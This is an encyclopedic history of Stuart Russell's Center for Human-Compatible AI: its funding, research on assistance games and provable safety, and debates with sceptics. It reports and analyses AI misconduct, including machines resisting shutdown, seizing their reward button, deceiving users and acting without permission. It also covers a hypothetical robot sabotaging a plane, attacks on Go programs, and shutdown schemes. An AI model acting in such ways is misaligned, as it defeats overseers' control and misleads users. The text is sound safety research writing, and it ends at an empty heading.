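Most of the centre's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had interviewed Russell in February 2014. Open Philanthropy's staff discussed funding him several times after that, and began considering a centre in 2016, when they made AI risk a major priority.

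Open Philanthropy's staff funded the centre mainly because they wanted AI safety to become an academic field. They expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps build a career on it, and they thought a well-funded group at a major university would secure the field's place within AI and machine learning. From studying how philanthropists create new fields, they had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. They also wanted to support Russell himself, because they knew of no other mainstream academic of his seniority who was so focused on the risks that worried them most.

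*PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from TerraSwarm, a Berkeley project that Abbeel also worked on, lists grants from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, and the Future of Life Institute as funding for the centre's research. But Open Philanthropy lists these among the grants Russell already had. The Leverhulme money was about $1.5 million over ten years, and the $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute matches his 2015 grant for value alignment and moral metareasoning. Another $280,000 came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Russell had already committed most of this money or soon would, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, so in practice CHAI's existence depended on Open Philanthropy's decision.

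Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, more than half of the first-year budget but only 16 percent of the eventual one. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the result, because the competition was severe and the decision was months away. It knew of nobody else who might soon contribute a large sum.

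Open Philanthropy also published a forecast, giving a 50 percent chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisers would consider CHAI's reputation in the field reasonably good. Since $2 million is nearly twice the grant's yearly average, Russell would have to raise more money or spend the grant faster than planned to reach that level.

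### The founders and their aims

The founding investigators had expertise in most of what an assistance game requires. Among the Berkeley investigators, Abbeel had worked on learning from demonstrations since his 2004 paper with Ng, Dragan studied how robots and people work together, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths built mathematical models of human thinking. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs such models to allow for human mistakes. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern, at Cornell, were experts on automated planning and on reasoning about what other agents know. At Michigan, Michael Wellman studied economic interactions between software agents, and Satinder Singh Baveja was a leading researcher in reinforcement learning.

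In the university's announcement of the centre, as TerraSwarm quotes it, Russell said that keeping AI under human control would take "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions". On his slides for the Puerto Rico meeting in 2015, he had put asterisks on both words of "provably beneficial". The announcement had no such qualification, although none of the theorems he and his colleagues had proved by then covered a machine in the real world.

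Open Philanthropy's list of possible research topics began with IRL, as an example of how to approach value alignment. The idea was to learn from several kinds of evidence, including text and video, as Russell had proposed the year before. Another topic was how to define a machine's goals with words such as "health" and "death". A machine can measure a patient's temperature but not her health, and doctors may disagree about what health includes. The list also covered the limits of human computation, human inconsistency, trade-offs between people, and whether values remain stable over long periods.

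*New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), the Future of Life Institute's report on the launch, gave the recent paper on cooperative IRL as an example of the centre's work. Russell described the basic idea to the Los Angeles Times in *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (Khan, 2016), adding that people do not always act according to their values. The same article covers a new centre at the University of Southern California, whose directors wanted to apply existing AI to social problems, such as preventing the spread of HIV among homeless young people. Russell said he would be pleased if CHAI produced something useful along the way, but that he was mainly interested in long-term questions of design.

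Selman described the centre's purpose differently. In an interview with Carmichael for *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, he called an arms race in autonomous weapons the most concrete risk he saw. He presented the centre as one of several new institutes for studying the harmful effects of AI, and said its researchers believed they could manage the risks. He did not mention IRL or machines that are uncertain about their goals. Evidently, the founders agreed that the subject deserved a centre but did not all have Russell's program in mind.

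### What a university centre made possible

Russell told Conn that he hoped to find and start training excellent doctoral students and postdocs. By September 2020, CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty members, about 25 doctoral students and a staff of five (Russell, 2020, *Progress Report*). Over the next year and a half, it added eight graduate students, a postdoc and eight more affiliates, including a philosopher and the writer Brian Christian (Russell, 2022, *CHAI Progress Report*).

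According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Andrew Critch took leave from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to help launch CHAI, and became its first research scientist in 2018. In April 2018 the doctoral student Rohin Shah began publishing the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of new research that grew out of his emails to colleagues at the centre and let people outside Berkeley follow the field.

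The centre held its first annual workshop in May 2017. The fifth, held online in 2021, had over 150 participants from more than 100 institutions. In spring 2020 Russell taught a graduate course, "Foundations for Beneficial AI", with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv. Its main subject was how to make decisions on behalf of many people, which the game with one person and one robot does not cover. The 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook brought the new ideas to far more students. It explains the risks of the standard model and includes most of the technical results from CHAI's papers.

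In the 2020 report, Russell writes that his approach had to become normal in mainstream research rather than stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". CHAI therefore sent most of its papers to the most selective conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics, where reviewers with no particular interest in safety would judge them. The drawback was that such reviewers tend to favour a neat theorem or a better experimental result over an argument about machines that do not yet exist.

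In its own report, CHAI credits these papers with helping to make AI safety respectable. AAAI, the field's main professional society, expressed a similar view in January 2025, when it gave Russell a $25,000 prize for his theoretical work on provably beneficial AI and his leadership in creating the field of AI safety (AAAI, 2025). It is harder to say how much of the change was due to CHAI, because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew far more attention to the risks of AI than any research centre could have.

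### Research beyond IRL

Assistance games remained central to CHAI's program, and its researchers were fairly open about the games' limits. In his 2020 report, Russell calls the off-switch game a partial solution because a robot with a faulty prior may still resist being turned off, which concedes much of Carey's objection. He adds that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce machines that sometimes ignore their users' instructions.

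Other projects dealt with problems that IRL does not address, such as how a machine should serve people who disagree about the facts. Suppose Ana and Ben share a gardening robot. Ana is 90 percent sure that it will rain on Saturday, and Ben is 90 percent sure that it will not. If they split the robot's time equally, each gets half. But if they agree that it will work for Ana if it rains and for Ben if it stays dry, each expects to get 90 percent of its time, so both prefer this agreement. Its drawback is that whoever is wrong about the weather gets nothing. A robot that gave their wishes fixed weights would have no reason to propose such an agreement. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that fixed weights are appropriate under certain conditions when people share beliefs, and CHAI researchers extended his theorem to people whose beliefs differ.

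In a second line of research, CHAI researchers and their collaborators looked for weaknesses in existing systems. They found a simple way to beat Go programs that play better than any human. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, calls the strategy silly and says no person would fall for it. He uses the result to argue that a system that seems to work is not good enough, and that designers must be able to prove it will also work in unexpected situations. The Go result is good evidence that impressive performance can hide serious faults, but it does not show that anyone can prove a large neural network is free of them. Russell points out that nobody understands how such networks work.

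The centre also studied the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. In 2022 Micah Carroll, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan published a method for estimating how a recommendation system would change its users' preferences, and for penalizing such changes. The method gave researchers a way to test Russell's warning about clicks. CHAI goes further in its general reports, saying that these systems have already driven people towards extremes, but the method alone does not establish this.

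In October 2022 the National Science Foundation paid for a workshop on "provably safe and beneficial AI", the first CHAI workshop with government funding. The 51 participants included specialists in programming languages, control theory and safety engineering. They aimed to plan research on systems that engineers can verify because they understand how each part works. This research is a separate route to the proofs Russell had promised in 2016, since a robot that infers its owner's wishes perfectly can still fail because of a software error.

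### Where its people went

Several of CHAI's first students became professors. Hadfield-Menell went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jaime Fernández Fisac to Princeton, both in July 2021, and Andrea Bajcsy later joined Carnegie Mellon. They could then train their own students, as Open Philanthropy had hoped when it set out to build a field.

Others went to companies. Shah joined DeepMind's technical safety team for artificial general intelligence, Russell reported in 2022, and Michael Dennis also went to DeepMind the following year. Graduates in such jobs can influence the most advanced systems directly, but CHAI was set up to change how the whole field designs AI, and DeepMind had already chosen its methods. Adam Gleave instead went to FAR.AI, a new AI safety research organization. In December 2025 it brought more than 300 researchers to an alignment workshop (FAR.AI Staff,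 2025, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*).

### Later money, and who provided it

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021 with a grant of $11,955,246 over five years, a figure that includes a change made in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. It came to about $2.4 million a year, more than double the first grant but only a third of the $7 million Russell had hoped to spend.

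CHAI also received smaller grants. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs in November 2019. Other money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university researchers with staff and equipment. Open Philanthropy gave it $705,000 the same month for its work with CHAI and added $1,126,160 in February 2022, mainly for a computing cluster. A later grant for CHAI's interns began at $500,000 and had risen to $1,050,000 by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*. Together with the launch grant, these come to about $20.6 million.

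Open Philanthropy was by far CHAI's largest donor. According to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, it had given more than $17.1 million by June 2022, compared with almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and just over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy gave about 95 percent of the three donors' combined total. It also paid $17,000 to publicize *Human Compatible*, according to Good Ventures' *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*.

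A centre in this position could lose most of its budget if a single organization changed its priorities. It also has a reason to choose research that the organization likes, though the grant records contain no evidence that Open Philanthropy dictated its topics. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the $705,000 grant for Open Philanthropy, had written the 2015 research agenda with Russell and Tegmark. This is hardly surprising in such a small field, and Dewey was well qualified to judge the work, but he was not a detached outsider. In 2016, Open Philanthropy made the main argument for this kind of funding, that a long commitment from one source makes it easier to recruit people. A doctoral student needs about five years of support, and few funders were offering that for AI safety.

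### The centre in 2025 and 2026

Russell still directs CHAI, and in 2021 he also agreed to lead Berkeley's new Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. CHAI's second large grant, a five-year award, ended in January 2026, counted from the date of the award. That June, CHAI invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, held at Asilomar on the California coast.

The call for posters in CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) lists 15 subjects, starting with provably beneficial AI and then the safety of large language models. Assistance games share an entry with human-AI collaboration, and IRL is not listed by name. The list also includes bounded rationality, which Russell worked on with Subramanian more than thirty years earlier. The 2025 program was similarly mixed, with a talk on solving larger assistance games and a session on language models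 that researchers deliberately misalign to study them. One of the centre's newer faculty members uses data science to study inequality and healthcare, according to CHAI's *Our People*.

Russell has also worked to organize researchers beyond Berkeley, helping to found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a separate membership organization that held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. CHAI's ambition has changed little. In *Our Research*, the center describes itself as devoted to "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles" and says that current AI still works by maximizing a stand-in for what people value, such as clicks or money. By that account, the field had grown a great deal in ten years, but most of it was still building machines on the standard model.

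## The three principles of beneficial machines, from slides to book

In 2016, the year he founded CHAI, Russell was already summarizing its program for audiences in three lines headed "Three simple ideas". He reworded them over the next three years and published them in October 2019 in *Human Compatible* as principles for beneficial machines:

- "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." It places no value on its own survival, except as a means of helping people.
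- "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." Nobody gives it a finished objective.
- "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." It has to learn from what people do and say.

Quanta Magazine compared Russell's three principles with the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots in 1942. But *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an online summary of the book's argument, points out that Russell's principles are meant to guide researchers and developers. They are not commands to program into a machine. King (2020), in *A Human-Centered Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a report on one of Russell's lectures, describes them as informal. Researchers have to turn them into a mathematical problem, such as an assistance game, before proving anything about them.

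### How the wording changed

| | 2016 and January 2017 | Early 2019 | *Human Compatible* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | the robot | the robot | the machine |
| What it serves | human values | human preferences | human preferences |
| Human behavior is | "the best source" | "the source" | "the ultimate source" |

Russell's change from "values" to "preferences" was mostly a change of wording. In his January 2017 slides for *Provably Beneficial AI*, he described inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as learning a "value function", a technical term with no moral content. By early 2019, in a later talk with the same title, he called the same thing a reward function. He explains in the book that the word "values" had misled people into thinking he wanted to give machines a moral code, and they asked who would choose it. He had meant anything a person cares about, from the choice of pizza to the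 survival of humanity.

The word "preferences" has a drawback. A machine with good values, in the everyday sense, might refuse to help with a cruel plan, but a machine that serves preferences starts from what people want, even if it is cruel. Russell also uses "preference" to mean a ranking of complete possible futures, including gambles between them. This brings in an assumption from economics that people have such a ranking, and they may not.

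Calling behavior the "best" source of information implies that it is good evidence, while "ultimate" implies only that other evidence depends on it. In his 2022 essay, Russell counts choices, inaction, requests, commands, permissions, artifacts and even social structures as behavior. On this definition, it is hard to think of evidence that isn't behavior. Even brain scans depend on it, because researchers can interpret them only by comparing them with what people say and do. The revised principle is therefore easier to defend than the original but gives a designer less guidance.

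### Whose preferences?

The idea that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences comes from the assistance game, in which the robot's reward is the person's reward. Concern for people has to be designed in. In the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (2020), Russell rejected the view that a sufficiently intelligent machine would help people anyway, asking why it would not help Antarctic krill instead, since there are far more of them.

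The original game has only one person in it, and *Human Compatible* uses two household robots to show why this matters. One is loyal only to its owner, Harriet. When her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the UN Secretary-General, it delays the Secretary-General's plane by arranging a computer fault. The other gives everyone's preferences equal weight, so it leaves Harriet without dinner and goes to South Sudan, where people need its help more. Nobody but the owner would want the first robot around, and few customers would buy the second.

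Russell's starting point for combining preferences is John Harsanyi's theorem. If people share the same beliefs about the future, any policy that cannot be improved for one person without harming another maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities:

$$w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 + \dots + w_n U_n$$

The theorem does not specify the weights, and IRL cannot supply them. Suppose one housemate wants the thermostat at 18 degrees and the other wants it at 22. A robot could infer that each gains 1 from getting the preferred temperature and 0 otherwise. But a gain of 100 would explain the first housemate's behavior equally well, because multiplying all of someone's rewards by the same positive number changes none of their decisions. With that gain, the robot would always choose 18 degrees. This ambiguity hardly mattered to engineers in 2000, but it becomes a question of fairness once a machine serves two people.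 Asking how much each would pay doesn't settle it either, since a dollar usually means more to a poor person than to a rich one.

Russell's 2019 slides also mention Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets so much utility from whatever it receives that a machine maximizing total utility would give it everything.

Some people want others to suffer. If a man hates his neighbor so much that he would gain 15 units of utility from ruining her garden, while she would lose 10, a machine that added up their utilities would ruin it. On the 2019 slides, Russell's solution is to "zero out" such preferences, which leaves only her loss of 10. He lists pride and envy along with sadism. He told Quanta in 2020 that his gut feeling was that programmers could successfully give harmful preferences less weight. But his 2022 essay treats evil preferences, and the desire to have more than others, as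 open research problems.

Giving sadistic preferences zero weight seems right, but it makes an exception to the rule that the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Observing behavior cannot settle which preferences shouldn't count, so somebody has to decide, and that decision is a small part of the moral code that Russell did not want to write.

### How an uncertain machine can be useful

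The requirement of initial uncertainty rests on the off-switch theorem, which shows that an uncertain machine has a reason to let a person stop it. But uncertainty alone is not enough, because a machine that cannot learn more acts on the average of the possibilities, as in the paperclip game. The principle of uncertainty therefore depends on the principle about behavior, since what separates the machine from the standard model is the information about preferences it receives while running.

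An obvious worry is that a machine unsure of everything people want will be too cautious to do anything. Russell answers it on his 2019 slides with the request to fetch some coffee. The request tells the robot that coffee is worth more to the person than it would otherwise have assumed, with everything else unchanged. Suppose there is also a vase in the hallway. If the robot doesn't know the value $\theta_c$ of coffee or the value $\theta_v$ of the vase, the expected gain from a plan compared with doing nothing is

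$$E[\theta_c]\,\Delta c + E[\theta_v]\,\Delta v,$$

where $\Delta c$ and $\Delta v$ are the changes the plan makes to the coffee and the vase. If the robot walks around the vase, $\Delta v$ is zero, and it can fetch the coffee without knowing what the vase is worth.

Russell adds that leaving things alone is usually good because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. The arrangement is therefore also evidence of what they want. Suppose a robot thinks a family is equally likely to care or not care about the vase. If they care, the vase has a 95 percent chance of surviving a year in a busy hallway, and if they don't, only 20 percent. Finding it intact after a year raises the probability that they care to about 83 percent. But a damp patch on the ceiling may also have been there for a year because nobody could afford to repair it. On his slide, Russell calls noninterference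 only "(usually)" good, and a robot that took it as a firm rule would preserve many things people dislike.

In his 2022 essay, he adds that even a machine that knows nothing about a person's preferences can help by giving them more options. It could, for example, clear snow from a path without knowing where they want to go.

Uncertainty about objectives can also be useful in simple systems. Designers of image classifiers have typically treated all mistakes as equally bad, although labeling a person as a gorilla is much worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. Russell proposes making classifiers uncertain about how bad their errors are. Suppose a classifier has a 5 percent chance of being wrong about a photo. If every mistake has a loss of 1, labeling the photo has an expected loss of 0.05. If there is a 1 percent chance that the mistake would have a loss of 1,000 instead, the expected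 loss rises to about 0.55. If saying "don't know" has a loss of 0.2, the classifier should then say that and ask someone.

The word "initially" appeared in every draft and allows the machine's uncertainty to shrink. Sean Carroll asked whether such machines would become set in their ways as they aged. Russell replied that a machine could come to resemble Jeeves, the butler in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who knows what his employer wants better than the employer does. He thought it very unlikely that a machine would ever become certain, because people don't know all their own preferences. For example, nobody knows how people would feel about a sky of a different color, and Russell had never tried durian, a strong-smelling fruit that people tend to love or hate.

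Russell conceded that the machine's growing confidence could be trusted only if its prior covered every possible structure of human preferences, a requirement he called "a tall order". People's answers are also less useful when they don't know their own preferences. If a robot asked Russell whether he would like durian for dinner, he could only guess.

### Behavior as evidence

The third principle is based on the theory of IRL, and the usual objection is that people often act against their own interests. In his TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell addressed the worry that a robot would learn to behave as badly as its owner. He said it would not copy her behavior. If she keeps raiding the fridge, the robot would try to understand why, and might help her resist.

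To do that, the robot has to know which of her actions are mistakes. Russell told Carroll about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between the self that experiences events and the self that remembers them. People tend to judge an experience by its worst moment and its end. Suppose a patient's pain during a medical procedure is 2 in the first minute and 8 in the second. A longer procedure adds a third minute at 4, which raises the total pain from 10 to 14. But if the patient remembers the average of the worst and last minutes, she remembers the longer procedure as a 6 and the shorter one as an 8, so she may choose the longer one again.

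Russell suggested that this choice might be rational rather than a mistake, because a bad memory can trouble someone for life. If each recollection hurts as much as the remembered score, the longer procedure is better for a patient who relives it more than twice. A machine that observes only her choice cannot determine whether she is confused or sensibly protecting herself from later pain.

Another difficulty, according to Russell's essay, is that people organize their actions into layers of goals. Someone typing one character may also be writing a sentence, finishing a chapter and trying to get a doctorate. A machine has to work out which of these goals an action serves before it can tell what the action reveals about the person's preferences.

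Some preferences may also be inconsistent. If a woman prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple, and pineapple to sausage, no machine can give her a pizza she wouldn't want to exchange for another. Russell answers that she presumably prefers any of them to starving, so the machine can still make sure she eats.

Treating behavior as evidence reduces a machine's incentive to seize control of its own reward signal. In his January 2017 slides, Russell proposed treating the signal as a human action that carries information about the true reward. A robot rewarded for each press of a thumbs-up button can earn rewards by pressing the button on its own. But if it treats its owner's presses as evidence of what she wants, pressing the button gives it no information and spoils a useful source of evidence.

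### Preferences that change

Russell told Carroll that the hardest conceptual part of his research agenda was probably the gap between real people and the idealized person with stable, consistent preferences, and that stability was especially difficult. In his 2022 essay, he asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

If a machine should serve the preferences a person ends up with, it can succeed by changing the person. Someone who reads difficult novels might find them satisfying 6 times out of 10. A machine could gradually turn him into a fan of quiz shows, which would satisfy him 9 times out of 10. By his original tastes, the new life would rate only 2 out of 10. Under the first principle, the machine should maximize the realization of human preferences, but the principle doesn't specify whether to use his original tastes or his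 new ones.

Keeping preferences fixed isn't an option either, because newborn babies have hardly any of the preferences they will have as adults. Russell suggests that children acquire some preferences through a process resembling IRL, by absorbing those that would explain the behavior of the people around them. This idea is closer to the purpose of his 1998 paper, explaining how people and animals behave.

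As a remedy, Russell proposes in the Quanta interview that machines learn our "meta-preferences", our preferences about which ways of changing preferences are acceptable. Someone might be happy for a teacher to change their taste but not for an algorithm to do so in secret. Learning meta-preferences would rule out some obvious manipulation, but they can change too, and someone who has been skillfully manipulated may approve of the method afterwards.

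### Norms in place of preferences

Other researchers think preferences are the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. They think the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. Carroll had worked with Russell on recommendation systems that change their users' preferences.

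Part of their case is that some values have no common scale. Russell's example of a teenager choosing between work as a librarian and work as a coal miner can illustrate this. Suppose she knows both jobs well and prefers neither. If they were worth the same to her, a small raise for librarians would make her prefer the library. If she still has no preference after the raise, no pair of numbers can represent her attitude to the two jobs. She may be reasonable, but she does not meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 conditions, which require a person to be able to compare any two outcomes.

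Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that expected utility theory can't be used to judge which preferences are morally acceptable, but role-based standards can. We ask a doctor to meet the standards of the profession, not to maximize the satisfaction of a patient's preferences or humanity's. An assistant with suitable standards would neither delay the Secretary-General's plane nor abandon Harriet to help people in South Sudan.

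The proposal also has weaknesses. Powerful groups may dominate the negotiations, and existing standards offer little guidance on questions nobody has faced, such as the color of the sky. A defender of Russell could add that people accept standards because they prefer the results. Russell's broad definition of behavior already includes permissions and social structures, so his machine could learn from norms. But it would treat a norm as evidence of what people want and might break it if other evidence were strong enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the norm itself to guide the machine, which seems safer while machines are bad at judging exceptions.

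### What "provably" promises

On a slide from January 2017, Russell set out how he hoped to prove that a machine is beneficial. Researchers define a formal problem, F, and assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well. They then look for a theorem that the person is better off with the robot. For a game in which $\theta$ stands for the person's preferences, we could write it as

$$E_\theta\left[V_\theta(\text{with a robot that solves } F)\right] \geq E_\theta\left[V_\theta(\text{without the robot})\right].$$

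Russell assumed that the robot solves F arbitrarily well because he wanted a problem for which greater ability would make the machine more helpful rather than more dangerous, so that the guarantee would hold however intelligent the machine became.

Such a theorem can show that nothing in F gives the machine a reason to work against the person, but it does not show that a particular machine solves F or that F describes the real world. In the assistance game, F includes a model of how people's behavior depends on their preferences. If that model is wrong, the theorem is still true but irrelevant. In his 2022 essay, Russell claims only that the robot's value to people is nonnegative "under certain assumptions" about its prior. The guarantee also applies only to the average. If a robot benefits 99 people by 1 each and harms one person by 20, the average gain is still 0.79.

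Russell knew how far this was from a real machine, and he ended the slide by proposing to move the framework gradually towards reality. *Human Compatible* takes a step in that direction by describing the kind of theorem he would eventually like to see. It would show that, with very high probability, a machine built from several learning components will serve people very nearly as well as the best possible machine with the same computing power and physical abilities. This is bounded optimality from 1995, with human benefit as the utility function. Russell says in the book that researchers are a long way from proving such a theorem for really intelligent machines.

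Russell described another gap to Sean Carroll. Engineers can prove that a program never overwrites its own basic rules, but they would also have to prove that it never persuades a person to overwrite them. He compared this with computer security, where a provably correct protocol can still leak secrets. For example, attackers have bounced a laser off an office window to listen to someone typing. A machine that talks to people always has a channel like this, and proving that it is closed would require a theory of what people can be talked into.

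### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Russell was one of the authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, along with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others. Zhi-Xuan and Joseph Halpern, one of CHAI's founding investigators, were also among them. They propose three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that others can check. In a simple case, the proof shows that

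$$\Pr\left[\text{the effects satisfy the specification} \mid \text{world model}\right] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

For a coffee robot, the world model might include upper limits on how fast a child can run and how far hot liquid can splash. The specification might be that the robot must not scald anyone, with $\delta$ set at one in a million per day.

| | Assistance game | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
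| What people want | The machine learns it | A specification defines which effects are acceptable |
| What a proof shows | People are at least as well off on average | The system stays within the specification with a stated probability |
| What has to be right | The prior and the model of human behavior | The specification and the world model |

In a January 2017 list of routes to good AI systems, Russell put "constraints on a smart system" separately from value alignment. Guaranteed safe AI is closer to the constraints. A list of forbidden harms can be much shorter than an account of everything people want, and an engineer can check a system against it whether or not the system is uncertain about human preferences. But like King Midas's wish, the specification can leave out things people care about, so a robot proven not to scald anyone may still ruin the carpet. The proposal also needs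 a world model good enough to predict the relevant harm, which is far easier to build for a robot handling hot coffee than for a system that advises millions of people.

### The textbook changes its definition

Russell and Norvig revised the foundations of their textbook for its fourth edition, published in 2020. Russell's 2019 slides summarize the change in two diagrams. People give the machine its objective in the first three editions, but in the fourth the objective is a "latent variable". The machine can't observe it directly and has to infer it from its effects on human behavior. The preface says the book no longer assumes that the machine knows a fixed objective.

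Russell and Norvig acknowledge that, despite the new definition, nearly all of the book's technical material still follows the standard model, because nearly all AI research had done so. The new framework appears in sections on the off-switch problem, assistance games and IRL. In his 2022 essay, Russell wrote that researchers would have to rebuild each area of AI, including search, planning and reinforcement learning, without assuming a known objective.

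### Russell in October and November 2026

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model had become less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

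Russell was not surprised, according to InternetUA's report of his interview with The Information in October. A machine that follows his second principle should ask permission when it is unsure, so the failure fits his diagnosis. The failure does not confirm the diagnosis, however, because a machine that is generally uncertain can also fail to ask when it is wrongly confident about a particular case.

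In the interview, he called perfect alignment unattainable and regretted having introduced the term in 2014. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself. The regret applies to some of his own language, such as his 2014 call for "provably aligned" intelligence. He was more careful in his principles, which never required the machine to finish learning. He also criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and called instead for governments to certify models before release, as they do with passenger aircraft.

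In November Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that AI systems should remain uncertain about their goals, as Daily Baltic reported. When they lack information, he said, they should put humanity's interests before the individual user's. This would stop Harriet's loyal robot from tampering with the plane, but it leaves open how a machine should determine humanity's interests. He also warned that developers train chatbots to please people, so they may tell users what they want to hear even when it is false. In the terms of his 2017 slides, such a chatbot treats approval as the goal when it should treat it as evidence of what would help.

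He also called for a universal way to shut down AI agents, using a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. In the off-switch game, a robot leaves its switch alone because it expects the person's decision to be informative. The code, like the separate shutdown module that Carey asked for in 2017, would have to work on machines without that expectation.

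## Public debates with sceptical AI researchers, 2014 to 2019

Many of Russell's colleagues doubted that his program addressed a real problem. Between 2014 and 2019 he argued with some of the best known in magazines, on the online forum Edge and on Facebook. They disagreed about how soon dangerous machines might exist, whether a machine with no survival instinct would resist shutdown, whether people would correct faulty objectives in time, and whether real intelligence includes understanding what people mean. The participants often treated these as a single question, although someone can agree with Russell on only some of them.

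### The Edge discussion of November 2014

Lanier compared the fear of AI to religion and also argued that the fear directs attention to the wrong part of the machine. He imagined cheap 3-D printed drones that fly around killing people. Because the victims would die whether teenagers or an algorithm had sent the drones, he argued, society should worry about controlling drones and not about the algorithm. Edge's editor, John Brockman, invited replies, and 18 people responded, including Russell.

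The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was another. In a Robohub post from the same week, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". A Roomba circles a dirty patch until its sensors stop detecting dirt, but it can't tell a person from any other obstacle and has no concept of a house. A malevolent machine would need intentions and a deep understanding of people, and Brooks thought that faster computers would supply neither. Engineers had been building aircraft for over a century before one could land on a branch like a bird, and that required working out the mathematics of stalling as well as adding computing power. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years.

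Brooks also cited a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI. The experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and forecasters tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing. He concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, which would make his own estimate of several centuries a guess too.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people who fear AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal and doesn't supply the goal itself. He argued that human despots get their desire for power from natural selection, which has never acted on machines. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, accepted that intelligence and goals are separate, but replied that taking control would help with almost any goal.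 Even a machine that only calculates digits of pi would benefit from having more computers and no people who might interrupt it.

Russell took the title of his reply, *Of myths and moonshine*, from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on September 11, 1933, dismissed the hope of getting energy from atoms as moonshine. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. Russell wrote that the gap between an authority's "impossible" and the solution can be hours, not the centuries Brooks had suggested. He answered Pinker's point by saying that the concern had always been about machines that are very good at making decisions but have the wrong utility function, not about evil intentions.

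The Rutherford story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, pointed out that experts had also promised nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities. He added that engineers would build safeguards into AI with the same common sense they apply to table saws and food processors, and that progress was slow enough to leave people "wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

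Russell answered Pinker in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a magazine article adapted from *Human Compatible*. He wrote that a culture of safety consists of people who point out how things may fail and then prevent it, so it makes little sense to cite that culture as a reason for them to keep quiet. He also noted that advanced societies had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. Pinker could reply that neither accident came close to ending civilization, and that engineers learned from both. Their underlying disagreement is over whether anyone would be able to learn from the first serious accident with a highly capable machine.

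### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

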